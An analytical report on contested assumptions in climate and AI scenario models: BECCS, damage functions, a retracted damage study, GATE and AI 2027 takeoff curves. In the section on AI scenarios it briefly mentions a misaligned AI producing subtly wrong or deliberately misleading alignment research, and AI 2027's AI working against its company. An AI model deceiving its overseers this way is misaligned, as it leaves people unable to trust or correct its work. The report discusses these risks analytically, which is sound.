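*Expert assessment concludes negative emissions scenarios may not deliver* (Vaughan and Gough, 2016) describes a one-day workshop where 18 experts judged the assumptions behind BECCS. The experts worked in three groups, covering bioenergy, carbon capture, and wider matters such as policy. They scored ten assumptions from 0 to 4, both for influence on model results and for quality, which covered plausibility, available data and agreement among specialists. Vaughan and Gough put an assumption in a "danger zone"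 if its influence scored above 2 and its quality below 2.

Seven of the ten assumptions ended up there, including all three about bioenergy (land, crop yields and its share of the energy supply) and all three about society (policy, public acceptance, and checks that the whole chain really removes carbon). The engineering assumptions scored much better, and everyone in the carbon capture group gave high marks to the assumed share of carbon dioxide that a plant can capture.

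Only four to six people scored each assumption, and all but one of the 18 worked at British institutions, so the scores are structured opinion rather than measurements. But the decade since has mostly supported the experts' doubts about scale. Most of the scenarios had BECCS starting in 2020. According to *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Edwards, Geden and colleagues, 2026), people now remove 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, nearly all of it with forests and other long-established methods. Novel methods, including BECCS, remove 2 million tonnes. Even the low end of the 2014 range for BECCS in 2050 is about a thousand times as much.

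The table compares current removal with countries' pledges and with the most ambitious 1.5 °C scenarios, in billions of tonnes a year.

| | Now | 2030 | 2035 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All removal, scenarios | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 8.8 |
| All removal, country pledges | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Novel methods only, scenarios | 0.002 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 3.5 |

Novel removal has been growing by 40% a year, about as fast as successful technologies such as solar power. At that rate it would reach about 0.011 billion tonnes in 2030, less than a sixth of the 0.07 billion in the scenario. To reach the scenario figure, it would have to double every year. Plants that exist or are under construction would provide 0.008 billion tonnes, and companies have recently built only a fifth of the capacity they planned. Demand is also fragile, because Microsoft alone has bought 82% of the novel removal credits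 sold so far.

Removal is nevertheless the smaller part of these scenarios. Edwards and colleagues find that in cost-effective scenarios compatible with the Paris Agreement, emission cuts account for at least 80% of the mitigation needed to reach net zero. It is therefore an exaggeration to describe the scenarios as a plan to burn fossil fuels now and clean up later.

The 2026 climate scenarios limit carbon removal mainly by how fast it can plausibly grow. Van Vuuren and colleagues asked the IAM teams to assume plausible rates of deployment and to keep underground storage within technical and environmental limits. Their lowest scenario needs less removal because emissions fall quickly. Another scenario cuts emissions later and then removes carbon on a very large scale so researchers can study whether the climate recovers.

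The limits are looser after 2100, when simple rules extend the scenarios to 2500. Van Vuuren and colleagues cite 1,460 billion tonnes as a prudent limit for underground storage and acknowledge that two of the extensions risk exceeding it. A third, which follows the large-scale removal scenario, keeps net removal at about 25 billion tonnes a year from 2100 to 2200. That totals about 2,500 billion tonnes, so it would also exceed the limit unless much of the carbon went somewhere other than underground. Van Vuuren and colleagues defend the extreme cases by arguing that estimates of the limits will change and that these runs show where climate models can't reproduce the removal that IAMs assume.

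### The argument over betting on removal

In October 2016, Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters called this reliance an "unjust and high-stakes gamble" in the journal *Science*. Their article is the best-known attack on it. A group led by Klaus Lackner, who works on removal technology, objected in a letter. The campaign website Geoengineering Monitor reprints the letter and Anderson and Peters's answer in *Responses to: The Trouble with Negative Emissions* (2016).

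Anderson and Peters start from a small carbon budget. Lackner's group agreed that it is small, and put it at 600 billion tonnes or less, about 15 years of emissions at the rate of the time. Anderson and Peters then say that nobody knows whether carbon removal can work at the scale the models assume. Lackner's group largely conceded this too, writing that removal "may fall short of closing the gap".

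The disputed claim is that expecting removal later leads to smaller cuts now. Lackner's group replied that Anderson and Peters had no evidence for it. They argued that governments had failed to cut emissions because each hoped others would do the work, and that ruling out removal would not make them cooperate. They added that removal might be less prone to this problem because it requires money rather than changes in behaviour. Anderson and Peters answered that fossil fuel use is considerably lower in scenarios without removal than in scenarios with it. This is true, but it only describes what planners in models do. It shows how much more the world would have to cut if it gave up on removal, but not whether any real minister has cut less because of it.

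Anderson and Peters's last premise is that if removal fails, poor countries and future generations will live with the warming, although they didn't choose the gamble. They conclude that governments should plan as if large-scale removal will never arrive, while still paying for research on it. If removal works, the world can aim for a lower temperature. This conclusion doesn't depend on the disputed step, because uncertain technology and an irreversible loss that falls on other people are enough to justify a plan that works without removal, provided the plan is affordable.

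Lackner's group compared carbon dioxide removal to throwing a life preserver to a drowning person, which may not save them but is hardly a gamble. Anderson and Peters replied that relying on removal, as the models do, is like jumping into a torrent on the promise of a life preserver that nobody has invented yet. Both comparisons are fair because they describe different decisions. Lackner's group was considering whether to develop removal, given the carbon dioxide already in the air, while Anderson and Peters were considering whether to emit more because removal may come later.

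In 2014, Fuss and colleagues, including Peters, had taken a position between the two. They warned that BECCS might become "a dangerous distraction", but they also reported that every pathway without removal costs substantially more, and thought the world was in no position to discard the option.

### Did the models make removal look normal?

*Scenarios* (2022), a chapter in a book about the IPCC, reviews the research on how IAMs influence policy. It reports that carbon removal appears in so many scenarios that it has come to seem inescapable, at the expense of alternatives that might be more realistic but are modelled less often in IAMs. The caveats in the original papers tend to get lost when other people use the scenarios. Critics add that scenarios with large amounts of removal let governments keep strict targets without strict policies. According to the campaign group AirClim (2021),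 discussion of "overshoot", in which the temperature passes a target and later comes back down, began when modellers gave IAMs the option of net removal.

This evidence is about how experts and negotiators talk, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the models had left removal out. The pledges in the table fit two readings. One is that the scenarios may not have persuaded governments to rely on removal, since one might expect governments that rely on it to plan for it. They have pledged less than half of what the scenarios use in 2050, and only about a third of countries mention novel methods in their mid-century strategies. Critics would answer that this lack of planning is the danger, because governments have adopted the temperature targets without arranging for the removal that the targets depend on.

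The modellers' defence is that they only worked out what the targets required. Some of the discussion among experts at Vaughan and Gough's workshop supports this, since they attributed the scale of BECCS largely to the 2 °C limit. Stopping the temperature rise takes some removal in any scenario, because agriculture will go on emitting methane and nitrous oxide and some industrial emissions are very hard to avoid. Fuss and colleagues also cite a comparison of ten climate models, which contain no economics, where two-thirds of the models required net removal after 2050. However, those models calculated emissions from a given path of atmospheric carbon dioxide that came from an IAM.

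The defence is much weaker for the amount of removal, because although the Paris targets do require removal, a large part of the net removal in the scenarios comes from the modellers' choices. *The role of negative carbon emissions in reaching the Paris climate targets* (Johansson, Azar and colleagues, 2020) found in two IAMs that net removal depends largely on how the modeller writes the target into the model. A limit that applies only in 2100 allows overshoot, while one that applies in every year leaves little reason for it. Emmerling and colleagues' result also shows the effect of modellers' choices, since net removal fell by two-thirds between runs with the same target.

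### AI scenarios that rely on a later solution

BECCS illustrates a more general pattern in which a scenario ends well because it assumes an unproven capability will arrive on time and at scale. This assumption does most harm when people use it to justify doing less now, and when they would discover it was wrong only after the alternatives were gone. The comparisons with AI that follow are this report's own.

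The closest AI counterpart is the plan to let future AI do alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. In 2023, OpenAI announced a well-known version, in which a new team would build an AI researcher about as good as a human one and then use many copies of it to work out how to align far more capable systems. OpenAI dissolved the team the following year, but the plan still has defenders. They argue that people can judge research more easily than they can produce it, so a small human staff could check the work of many AI researchers.

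Discounting gives little reason to wait in AI scenarios, since a 5% rate reduces a cost three years away by only 14%. The main reason is that research labour may soon be far cheaper. This is a better reason than the climate models have, because the progress that makes AI more dangerous also makes it better at research, whereas burning coal doesn't improve carbon removal. AI that can do the research is therefore more likely to arrive on time than BECCS was.

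It will be harder to tell whether automated alignment research works than whether carbon removal does. Engineers can measure how much carbon dioxide they inject into a well. A misaligned AI system's alignment research may be subtly wrong or deliberately misleading, and the people checking it are relying on it because they couldn't solve the problem themselves. Anderson and Peters's advice applies to AI with little change. It means funding the research, but not using its expected results to justify building systems that would be unsafe without them.

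The scenario *AI 2027* has two endings, and the good one assumes that a solution arrives later. The leading company finds evidence that its most advanced AI is working against it. The company then slows down, returns to a design whose reasoning people can read, and uses a series of safer systems to reach an aligned superintelligence within months. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, says that it does not endorse many of the actions in this ending and that it considers the technical assumptions optimistic.

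The project also includes a catastrophic ending, but in that ending the company decides to keep racing. No third ending shows what happens if the company slows down and the safety work fails anyway. Readers could conclude that the decision to slow down is what matters, although the good ending depends just as much on the research succeeding.

Some growth models assume another kind of later solution, that people who lose their work to AI will quickly find other work. *GATE* has two options, instant re-employment (the default) and permanent displacement. Epoch AI says it chose these extremes for "analytical clarity", since anything in between would have to account for which tasks AI will take next. It also acknowledges that with instant re-employment "we may underestimate short-term unemployment and skill mismatches", and that with permanent displacement the model exaggerates the disruption.

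The choice has a large effect on output. Suppose again that AI supplies unlimited labour for the tasks it can do, while capital stays fixed. GATE's default equation then gives these results, relative to an economy in which people do everything:

| Tasks AI can do | Output if displaced workers stop working | Output if they move at once |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 3 times |
| 90% | 9 times | 42 times |

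The gap is so wide because the right-hand column assumes that every worker moves to tasks AI can't do. When AI can do 90% of tasks, each remaining task has ten times as many people. Many would be former accountants and drivers working as, say, nurses or electricians, without having spent any time retraining. At least GATE's users can switch this assumption off and see the difference, whereas readers of a published climate scenario usually can't do the same with BECCS.

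### GATE's planner

Epoch AI used a single planner in GATE to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete, and thinks this may give a reasonable forecast if the key markets are competitive. But it warns of a "substantial upward bias in the trajectory of the economy", because the planner, unlike a company, counts the benefit of research to everyone when deciding how much to spend. The planner also has perfect foresight about how much computing power full automation needs, so the risk of buying chips that turn out to be useless doesn't hold back its investment.

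These features help explain why the planner in the default run puts 20% of world output into AI at once. They might not always speed things up, because real companies race one another and could spend more than a planner with no rivals. A dominant company could also hold back a capable system for its own reasons. Epoch AI lists such behaviour among the things the model can't represent.

The externalities add-on addresses the shared benefits of research with one number, the "wedge" $\xi$. If spending on software research is $I$, the planner plans as if it were only $I/\xi$. With the default exponent, the growth that the planner expects is proportional to

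$$\left(\frac{I}{\xi}\right)^{0.14}$$

A wedge of 2 means that the planner values each research dollar as if it were 50 cents. Because the exponent is small, the expected gain from an extra dollar falls by only about 9%. If nothing else changes, the planner spends about 11% less on software research, and software progress slows by less than 2%. (These figures follow Epoch AI's verbal description, not its printed formula for the gain from an extra dollar. The formula omits a division by $\xi$, so a bigger wedge would make research look more attractive.) The wedge also doesn't change how the planner values chip purchases. On these figures, a moderate wedge corrects very little of the bias in software research that Epoch AI describes.

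The uncertainty add-on removes part of the planner's foresight. Suppose the planner thinks AI is equally likely to end up doing all tasks or to get stuck at 40% of them. It invests cautiously until a training run takes AI past 40%. Investment then jumps, because the planner knows that full automation is coming. Epoch AI expects uncertainty to lower or delay investment, both because the planner dislikes risk and because the average payoff looks smaller. But uncertainty also gives the planner a reason to invest more, since a larger training run is the only way to find out which possibility is true.

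Uncertainty thus mostly delays spending in GATE, whereas in the climate study of robust policies it brings emission cuts forward. This is because the climate planner's main risk is damage that gets worse while it waits, while GATE's planner risks only a poor return on its investment. AI does no harm in GATE, and the model has no alignment research for the planner to fund. If it included both, doubts about whether the research would succeed could be a reason to spend more on it early, or to buy fewer chips until it had succeeded.

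## Equations chosen without evidence: climate damage and explosive growth

Most of the disputed assumptions so far have been numbers, such as a growth rate, a floor cost or a discount rate. Modellers also choose the shape of their equations, and a wrong shape is harder to notice because several shapes can fit the same data and diverge only later. In climate economics, the equation with the weakest support is the damage function, which converts warming into lost output. The counterpart in takeoff models is the equation that converts research into further progress.

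### The damage function

In DICE, the loss of output is 0.3467% times the square of the temperature rise. The MIT economist Robert Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, called such functions "completely made up, with no theoretical or empirical foundation". Economic theory doesn't predict how output falls as temperature rises, and nobody has observed an economy over decades at 5 °C of warming. Studies of past weather cover short periods and small changes.

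Modellers therefore pick a simple curve and adjust it until the losses at 2–4 °C match the few percent of output that most economists expect. To justify the losses in the 2008 version of DICE, Nordhaus cited an IPCC estimate that 4 °C of warming could cost 1–5% of GDP. Pindyck found that the IPCC had taken that range from a survey of IAMs.

The shape of the damage function matters. Suppose, for example, that a modeller accepts DICE's estimate of the loss at 3 °C but thinks damage grows with the cube of the temperature rise.

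| Warming | Loss of output, square | Loss of output, cube |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| 3 °C | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 6 °C | 12% | 25% |

The curves differ by half a percentage point at 2 °C, which is very hard to detect in economic data, but by an eighth of world output at 6 °C.

Modellers must also decide whether warming reduces the level of output or its growth rate. In DICE, warming reduces the level, and affects growth only because a poorer world invests less. Pindyck expects a direct effect on growth, since money spent on sea walls and air conditioning can't pay for research or new factories. He cites a study of 136 countries in which higher temperatures slowed growth. Lost growth compounds, so over a century this choice can matter more than the exponent.

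"Completely made up" is a little unfair to DICE. An article from the Cato Institute explains that Nordhaus and his colleagues built the damage function by adding up damage estimates for separate industries and regions, although they did not fit it to historical data on output and temperature. The function therefore has some support at low temperatures but none at 5 °C and above, the range Pindyck mainly complains about.

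Many modellers respond to this kind of doubt with Monte Carlo simulation, but Pindyck (2015) argues in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* that this doesn't help. Drawing the coefficient of a squared term ten thousand times never tests a cubed term, and the probabilities for the coefficient are guesses too.

Pindyck also objects to how much a single input can change a model's results. The social cost of carbon is the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Nordhaus estimated it at 11 dollars in 2011, while Nicholas Stern's 2007 review for the British government implied more than 200, mainly because the two used different discount rates. A modeller who wants a strict or lax policy can choose inputs that support it, and using a computer model then gives that opinion what Pindyck calls a "veneer of scientific legitimacy".

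### Extreme outcomes

Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, thought unlikely disasters could dominate the whole calculation. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he combined 22 studies of how far a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet and allowed for the gases that thawing soils might release. He estimated a 5% chance of warming of more than 10 °C and a 1% chance of more than 20 °C within about two centuries, and called these figures "wildly uncertain". They now look too high. In 2021, the IPCC judged that a doubling would very likely cause between 2 and 5 °C of warming.

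His theoretical argument doesn't depend on those figures. Economists' welfare functions value an extra dollar more highly when people are poorer. Suppose a dollar is worth 1,000 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to a hundredth of its normal level. A one-in-a-thousand chance of such a collapse then adds as much to the expected value of saving a dollar for the future as all the ordinary outcomes together. A second hundredfold fall adds the same amount again if it is a thousand times less likely than the first, and so on for a third. The expected value stays finite only if each fall is more than a thousand times less likely than the one before.

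The probabilities of extreme outcomes shrink fast enough under a bell curve to keep the expected value of saving a dollar finite, but not under a "fat-tailed" distribution. Weitzman showed that fat tails arise naturally when people have to estimate the spread of outcomes from limited data. The expected value is then infinite, a result he named the dismal theorem.

Nobody takes the infinity literally. A modeller can remove it by ruling out outcomes beyond some point or by putting a finite value on the survival of civilisation. The answer then depends on the cutoff or value chosen, and nobody knows what it should be. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, this choice hardly affects the answer.

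Nordhaus stressed that Weitzman's dismal theorem holds only when fat tails are combined with strong aversion to risk. According to Weitzman, risk aversion need not be strong, as long as some remains when consumption approaches zero. Under either condition, whether warming could reduce consumption that far depends on the damage function. DICE's quadratic function reduces output by 35% at 10 °C of warming. A world that had grown for two centuries would still be much richer than today's, so the function rules out the disaster whatever probability is assigned to extreme warming. Weitzman's later paper, *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, gives numerical examples in which a quadratic function may considerably understate the losses.

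### A flawed model or no model

Pindyck does not oppose climate policy, which he compares to buying insurance. He would replace IAMs with a short calculation based on expert opinion. In his example, experts give a 20% chance of a 10% fall in GDP 50 years from now, a 10% chance of a 30% fall and a 5% chance of a 50% fall, so the expected loss is 7.5% of GDP. Dividing the present value of that loss by the emission cuts needed to prevent it gives a social cost of carbon.

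This is easy to follow, but it still depends on the discount rate. A loss of 7.5 dollars in 50 years is worth 4.6 dollars today at a rate of 1% a year, and 65 cents at 5%. Pindyck accepts this and suggests using a range of rates.

Metcalf and Stock (2015), in *The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy*, reply that officials need a number even if economists don't feel ready to give one. American agencies must weigh the costs and benefits of major rules. In 2006, the agency that sets fuel economy standards valued the benefit of lower carbon dioxide emissions at zero because it considered the benefit too uncertain to estimate. A federal appeals court rejected this in 2008, because the value was "certainly not zero". The agency then proposed 7 dollars a tonne, the average of 14 dollars and zero.

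Metcalf and Stock conclude that a model-based estimate with regular updates and outside review is better than one from a panel of experts working without models. Weyant (2017), in *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change*, adds that much of the uncertainty comes from gaps in the science and would remain under any method.

Defenders of IAMs also argue that experts have models in their heads, and that it is better to write those models down. Pindyck answers that an IAM's equations are already expert opinion (the modeller's), and that an opinion is easier to judge when stated in three lines than when built into a large program. He is right about big models, but less so about DICE, whose damage function fits on one line. Writing it down makes criticism possible but adds no evidence for the function, and a reader who sees only the squared version won't learn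 how much the results depend on that exponent.

### A retracted estimate

Researchers have also tried to estimate damage from data. Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) did so in "The economic commitment of climate change", which *Nature* published in April 2024. They examined how past changes in temperature and rainfall had affected economic growth and projected the effects forward. Their main estimates were a 19% loss of income within 26 years and a cost of 38 trillion dollars a year by 2049. They retracted the paper on 3 December 2025.

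Retraction Watch (2025) describes two critiques that *Nature* published that August, one of which concerned data from Uzbekistan. The original method implied that warming would cut world output by 62% by 2100, about three times as much as similar earlier studies had found. When the critics left out the Uzbek data, the result was consistent with those studies. The Times of Central Asia reports that the faulty figures covered 1995 to 1999, so about five years of data from one country had produced roughly two-thirds of the estimated loss.

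Christof Schötz, who works at PIK and the Technical University of Munich, wrote the other critique. Regions with linked economies tend to have good and bad years together, so data from a thousand regions provide much less evidence than a thousand independent observations would. The paper had not allowed for this properly, and Schötz argued that correcting for it made the results statistically insignificant.

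After the team corrected the data and changed its method, the estimated loss of income fell only from 19% to 17%, with a wider range of uncertainty, but the retraction notice calls the changes "too substantial for a correction". According to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), the team will submit a new version, and the revised analysis still finds that damage by mid-century exceeds the cost of cutting emissions. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision still ignores correlations between distant regions in the same economic zone. The team answered that correlations weaken with distance. Because both the data and the method changed, the small change in the estimate doesn't show that the original was sound.

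By then, the Network for Greening the Financial System, a forum of central banks and financial supervisors, had recently used the paper to update its scenarios (EDHEC Climate Institute, *Climate economics isn't broken*). Other researchers had cited it 168 times. In *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism*, the political scientist Roger Pielke (2025) complains that *Nature* took more than 18 months to act after learning of the flaws.

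Estimating from data is still better than guessing, since critics could find the Uzbek error only because there were data to check. But small errors in estimated growth compound in a projection to 2100. A 62% loss is equivalent to growth being 1.3 percentage points lower each year for 75 years, and a 20% loss to 0.3 points. A central bank that uses the higher figure is relying on a one-point difference in annual growth, estimated from noisy data and assumed to last all 75 years.

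### An equation for takeoff

Takeoff models face the same difficulty with the equation for progress. The parallel is an inference from the equations, not one that the modellers draw. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software, equal to 1 at the start, and suppose that AI does all the research. A simple assumption is that the growth rate depends on how far the technology has already come:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=g_0A^{\varepsilon}$$

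Here $g_0$ is the initial growth rate. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, each doubling of $A$ raises the growth rate by 7%. If it is −0.2, each doubling lowers the rate by 13%. At zero the growth rate never changes and $A$ rises exponentially. For any other value the solution is

$$A(t)=\left(1-\varepsilon g_0t\right)^{-1/\varepsilon}$$

When $\varepsilon$ is positive, the bracket shrinks to zero at time $1/(\varepsilon g_0)$, and $A$ becomes infinite. When $\varepsilon$ is negative, the bracket keeps growing, and progress keeps slowing but never stops. The table uses $g_0=1$ per year.

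| Time | $\varepsilon=0.1$ | $\varepsilon=0$ | $\varepsilon=-0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 9.3 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| 5 years | 1,024 | 148 | 32 |
| 9 years | 10 billion | 8,103 | 172 |
| 10 years | infinite | 22,026 | 243 |

Real software can't become infinitely efficient, so some limit the equation leaves out, such as chips, electricity or the best possible algorithm, must slow the growth before year 10. A modeller who uses a positive $\varepsilon$ therefore needs to specify that limit, because it determines where the takeoff ends.

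After two years, the fastest path is 1.7 times as high as the slowest. Published estimates of past software progress differ by more than that. They range from the computing needed for a given result halving every 9 months to it halving every 16 months, which is a 2.2-fold difference over two years. So two years of data would not be enough to tell the three paths apart, just as data from a world 2 °C warmer would hardly be enough to tell a squared damage function from a cubed one.

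### Which side of zero?

The value of $\varepsilon$ reflects two opposing effects. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which speeds up research, but it also uses up the easy ideas. With $R$ for research effort, a common form is

$$\text{growth rate}\propto R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

If the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to $A$, then $\varepsilon=\lambda-\beta$. Modellers often express the returns to research as the ratio $r=\lambda/\beta$, which is the number of times software efficiency can double for each doubling of research effort without progress slowing down. Growth explodes if $r$ is above 1 and fades if it is below.

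GATE's default exponents for software, 0.14 and 0.32, give an $r$ of 0.44 and an $\varepsilon$ of −0.18. These values are close to the slowest column in the table, although GATE applies the exponents to research spending rather than AI researchers. Lifland's median inputs for the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model also led to a slowdown. These figures come largely from judgement, and there are several problems with trying to replace them with measurements.

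If software has improved at a steady pace, $r$ equals the doubling time of research effort divided by the doubling time of efficiency. If effort has doubled every 12 months, $r$ is 1.33 and growth explodes when efficiency doubles every 9 months, but $r$ is 0.75 and growth fades when efficiency doubles every 16 months. The published range for software progress includes both outcomes. Deciding how to measure effort is harder. A modeller could count researchers, their pay or the computing power used for experiments. If the chosen measure doubles every six months, the same efficiency doubling times give an $r$ between 0.38 and 0.67.

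The 1.7-fold acceleration at Anthropic that Lifland and colleagues attributed to AI is not a measurement of $\varepsilon$, because AI is still taking over research tasks from people. Each task it takes over adds research effort and speeds up progress, even if $\varepsilon$ is negative. The equation describes what happens afterwards, when no human tasks are left to take over. The acceleration does show that AI can add a lot of useful research effort, which a sceptic might have doubted in 2025.

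There is also no reason for $\varepsilon$ to stay constant. It could be positive while good ideas are plentiful and turn negative as software approaches its limits. Ryan Greenblatt listed how returns fall near those limits among the most important questions about takeoff in his review for Epoch AI. He could not tell how GATE handled it.

### Bottlenecks

So far the equation has only one input, researchers, and they can multiply without limit. Research also needs computing power for experiments. Suppose that the two inputs, $X$ and $Z$, have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Effective research effort is then

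$$Y=\frac{2}{1/X+1/Z}$$

With both inputs at 1, $Y$ is 1. If $X$ rises to 10 while $Z$ stays at 1, $Y$ rises to about 1.8. With a million times as many researchers, $Y$ is just under 2. It cannot exceed 2 while $Z$ stays at 1, because $1/X$ is already close to zero and $1/Z$ is still 1.

For an elasticity $\sigma$ below 1, the most that unlimited growth in one input can achieve is $2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$:

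| Elasticity of substitution | Largest possible increase |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |
| 1 | no limit |

An error of 0.1 has a very large effect near the bottom of the table but little effect near the top. No company has ever had a million researchers and a fixed stock of chips, so any estimate from past data has to extrapolate far beyond that data.

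In the takeoff equation, a bottleneck can slow progress even if the returns to research, $r$, were well above 1. Once AI researchers are so plentiful that $Y$ is stuck near 2, adding more has no effect, but ideas still get harder to find, so the exponent $\varepsilon$ falls to $-\beta$. Believers in a fast takeoff can reply that better software reduces the computing each experiment needs, so $Z$ grows too. A sceptic will answer that the experiments that matter are those on the largest models, which keep needing more computing. Greenblatt pointed out that GATE does not separate experiments from other uses of computing, although he thought that companies used more computing for research than for either training their models or running them usefully.

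Economists have a similar argument about total output. Sceptics of explosive growth point to the Baumol effect: when some tasks become very cheap, the tasks that haven't improved take up a growing share of the economy and slow its growth. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that this effect was weaker in GATE than they had expected. With the default settings, economic growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30%, their threshold for "explosive", requires automating about 50–70% of tasks.

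GATE's equation for output explains part of this. If AI supplies unlimited labour for the tasks it can do and displaced workers move at once to the others, a rise in automation from 10% to 30% of tasks increases output by about 50%, even with no extra capital. Spread over two years, that is growth of 23% a year. The gain is one-off, so growth would drop back if automation stopped at 30%. The fast growth therefore depends as much on how quickly AI automates more tasks, which GATE ties to computing power, as on how strongly the tasks limit one another.

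Potlogea and Ho also turned on all three of GATE's optional settings that slow growth. They assumed that investors see a 50% chance that automation will never pass 30%, that displaced workers never find new tasks, and that the planner counts each research dollar as ten cents. Growth was still 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated, and it became explosive near full automation.

GATE's developers do not believe its default output. In it, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely, and the best plan for 2025 is to invest $25 trillion in AI, fifty times the investment planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. They could have added more bottlenecks until the results looked reasonable, but they worried that this would mean forcing the model to give the answer they wanted. That worry is fair, and it also applies to damage functions, which modellers adjust until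 the losses look reasonable.

Potlogea and Ho find it hard to justify confidence that explosive growth is either impossible or certain. Their simulations support this conclusion less than they appear to, because running one equation with many settings shows only what that equation implies. Potlogea and Ho also list omissions that could bias the equation in either direction. It leaves out robotics, slow adoption and market power on one side, and software that improves itself without needing a richer economy to pay for it on the other. Daron Acemoglu's estimate of about 1% over a decade has the opposite weakness, because it assumes that automation stops early. The two sides could agree on the elasticity and still disagree about growth, because only one expects AI to reach the remaining tasks soon.

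### The curve in AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published its first timelines model with the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The model estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI able to do the work of the company's best engineers much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods projected the growth of AI's time horizon, defined here as the length of task AI can complete 80% of the time. The horizon started at 15 minutes and took 4.5 months to double the first time. The forecasters gave about 40–45% weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

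A pseudonymous computational physicist, titotal, took this curve apart in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The doubling times form a series that adds up to a finite total:

$$4.5+4.05+3.65+\dots=\frac{4.5}{0.1}=45\text{ months}$$

The time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, and the formula gives complex numbers for later dates. The formula is the takeoff equation with the time horizon in place of $A$ and $\varepsilon$ set to 0.15. The horizon reaches infinity on the same date wherever it starts. AI that could manage only a nanosecond of work in 2025 would reach a horizon of a trillion years by that date. When a reader reran the full simulation from 15 nanoseconds, the median date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in mid-2026.

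The model treated many inputs as uncertain but fixed the 10% in every run. Pindyck's point about Monte Carlo simulation applies here, because the thousands of random draws never varied one of the inputs that mattered most. titotal also fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. Both matched the data closely, but by 2030 one had reached infinity and the other a horizon of a few months.

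Other criticisms concerned the code and how the project had presented it. The equation for AI's help with research implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had put the effect of AI at 3–30%. The second method appeared to start from a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen. Lifland answered that the fitted curve had informed those choices. A widely shared graph of the forecast did not come from the model, and Lifland agreed that it was not representative.

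The project paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. It set out its defence in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), shortly before it released a new model. The error in the research equation had brought the median date forward by about nine months. Fixing all the faults the two critics had found, and some smaller ones, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

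The project defended the curve itself and now thought it should have given faster-than-exponential growth more weight. Its main argument was that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would, by definition, have an infinite time horizon. If such a system is possible with a finite amount of computing, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The project added that long tasks share the same skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so AI that can handle a one-year task may need little more to handle a two-year one.

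The project's original write-up pointed out a weakness in this argument. METR grades AI on whether it completes a task, not on whether it beats a person, so even an excellent system may fail more often as tasks get longer, which would keep its horizon finite. titotal objected that an infinite horizon, taken literally, means a task that would take a person infinite time. Even if horizons do become infinite, the argument shows only that the curve must bend upwards at some point. That could happen next year or after another ten ordinary doublings, and nothing in the argument implies a steady 10%.

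The two sides also disagree about what a model like this is for. titotal thinks people shouldn't base life decisions on a model without strong theory or testing behind it. The project replies that people have to decide anyway, for instance whether to spend years at law school, and that "vibes+modeling" is better than vibes alone. Metcalf and Stock defended the social cost of carbon in much the same way. In both cases, the argument justifies building the model and using it alongside other evidence, but not showing readers one curve when another fits equally well and gives a very different date.

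In the model that replaced this one, the shape of the curve could still move the forecast by about two decades. The project later added revenue and coding-uplift methods, which do not use time horizons and so give an independent check on that curve. But the uplift method also assumes a particular shape, steady exponential growth in the gain from AI.

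## What a scenario claims: possible, plausible or likely

When two curves fit the same data equally well but give very different dates, a modeller who publishes one of them should tell readers how likely it is. Scenario builders usually claim that a scenario is possible, plausible or likely. A possible scenario is internally consistent and breaks no physical law. For the 2026 climate scenarios, Van Vuuren and colleagues call a scenario plausible if it has a "non-negligible likelihood" of happening, and implausible if its likelihood is too low to matter for the purpose of the exercise. They set no numerical threshold. A likely scenario has a relatively high probability, given current trends and common expectations.

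A scenario is possible, at least within the model, if the solver finds a solution. To call it plausible, a modeller also needs a believable chain of causes leading from the present to the outcome. To call it likely, the modeller has to compare it with everything else that might happen. People often move from one of these claims to a stronger one without new evidence, and readers can't tell this from the scenario's numbers. This happened with RCP8.5, a scenario used in a large share of the research on climate impacts.

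### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

RCP8.5 was the highest of the four Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), which researchers published in 2011 as common inputs for climate models. Its developers, Riahi, Rao and colleagues (2011), described it as a baseline with high emissions compared with the rest of the literature. Hausfather's *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario* (2019) places RCP8.5's forcing in 2100 near the 90th percentile of the existing baselines without climate policy. About 40 published scenarios reached a similar level.

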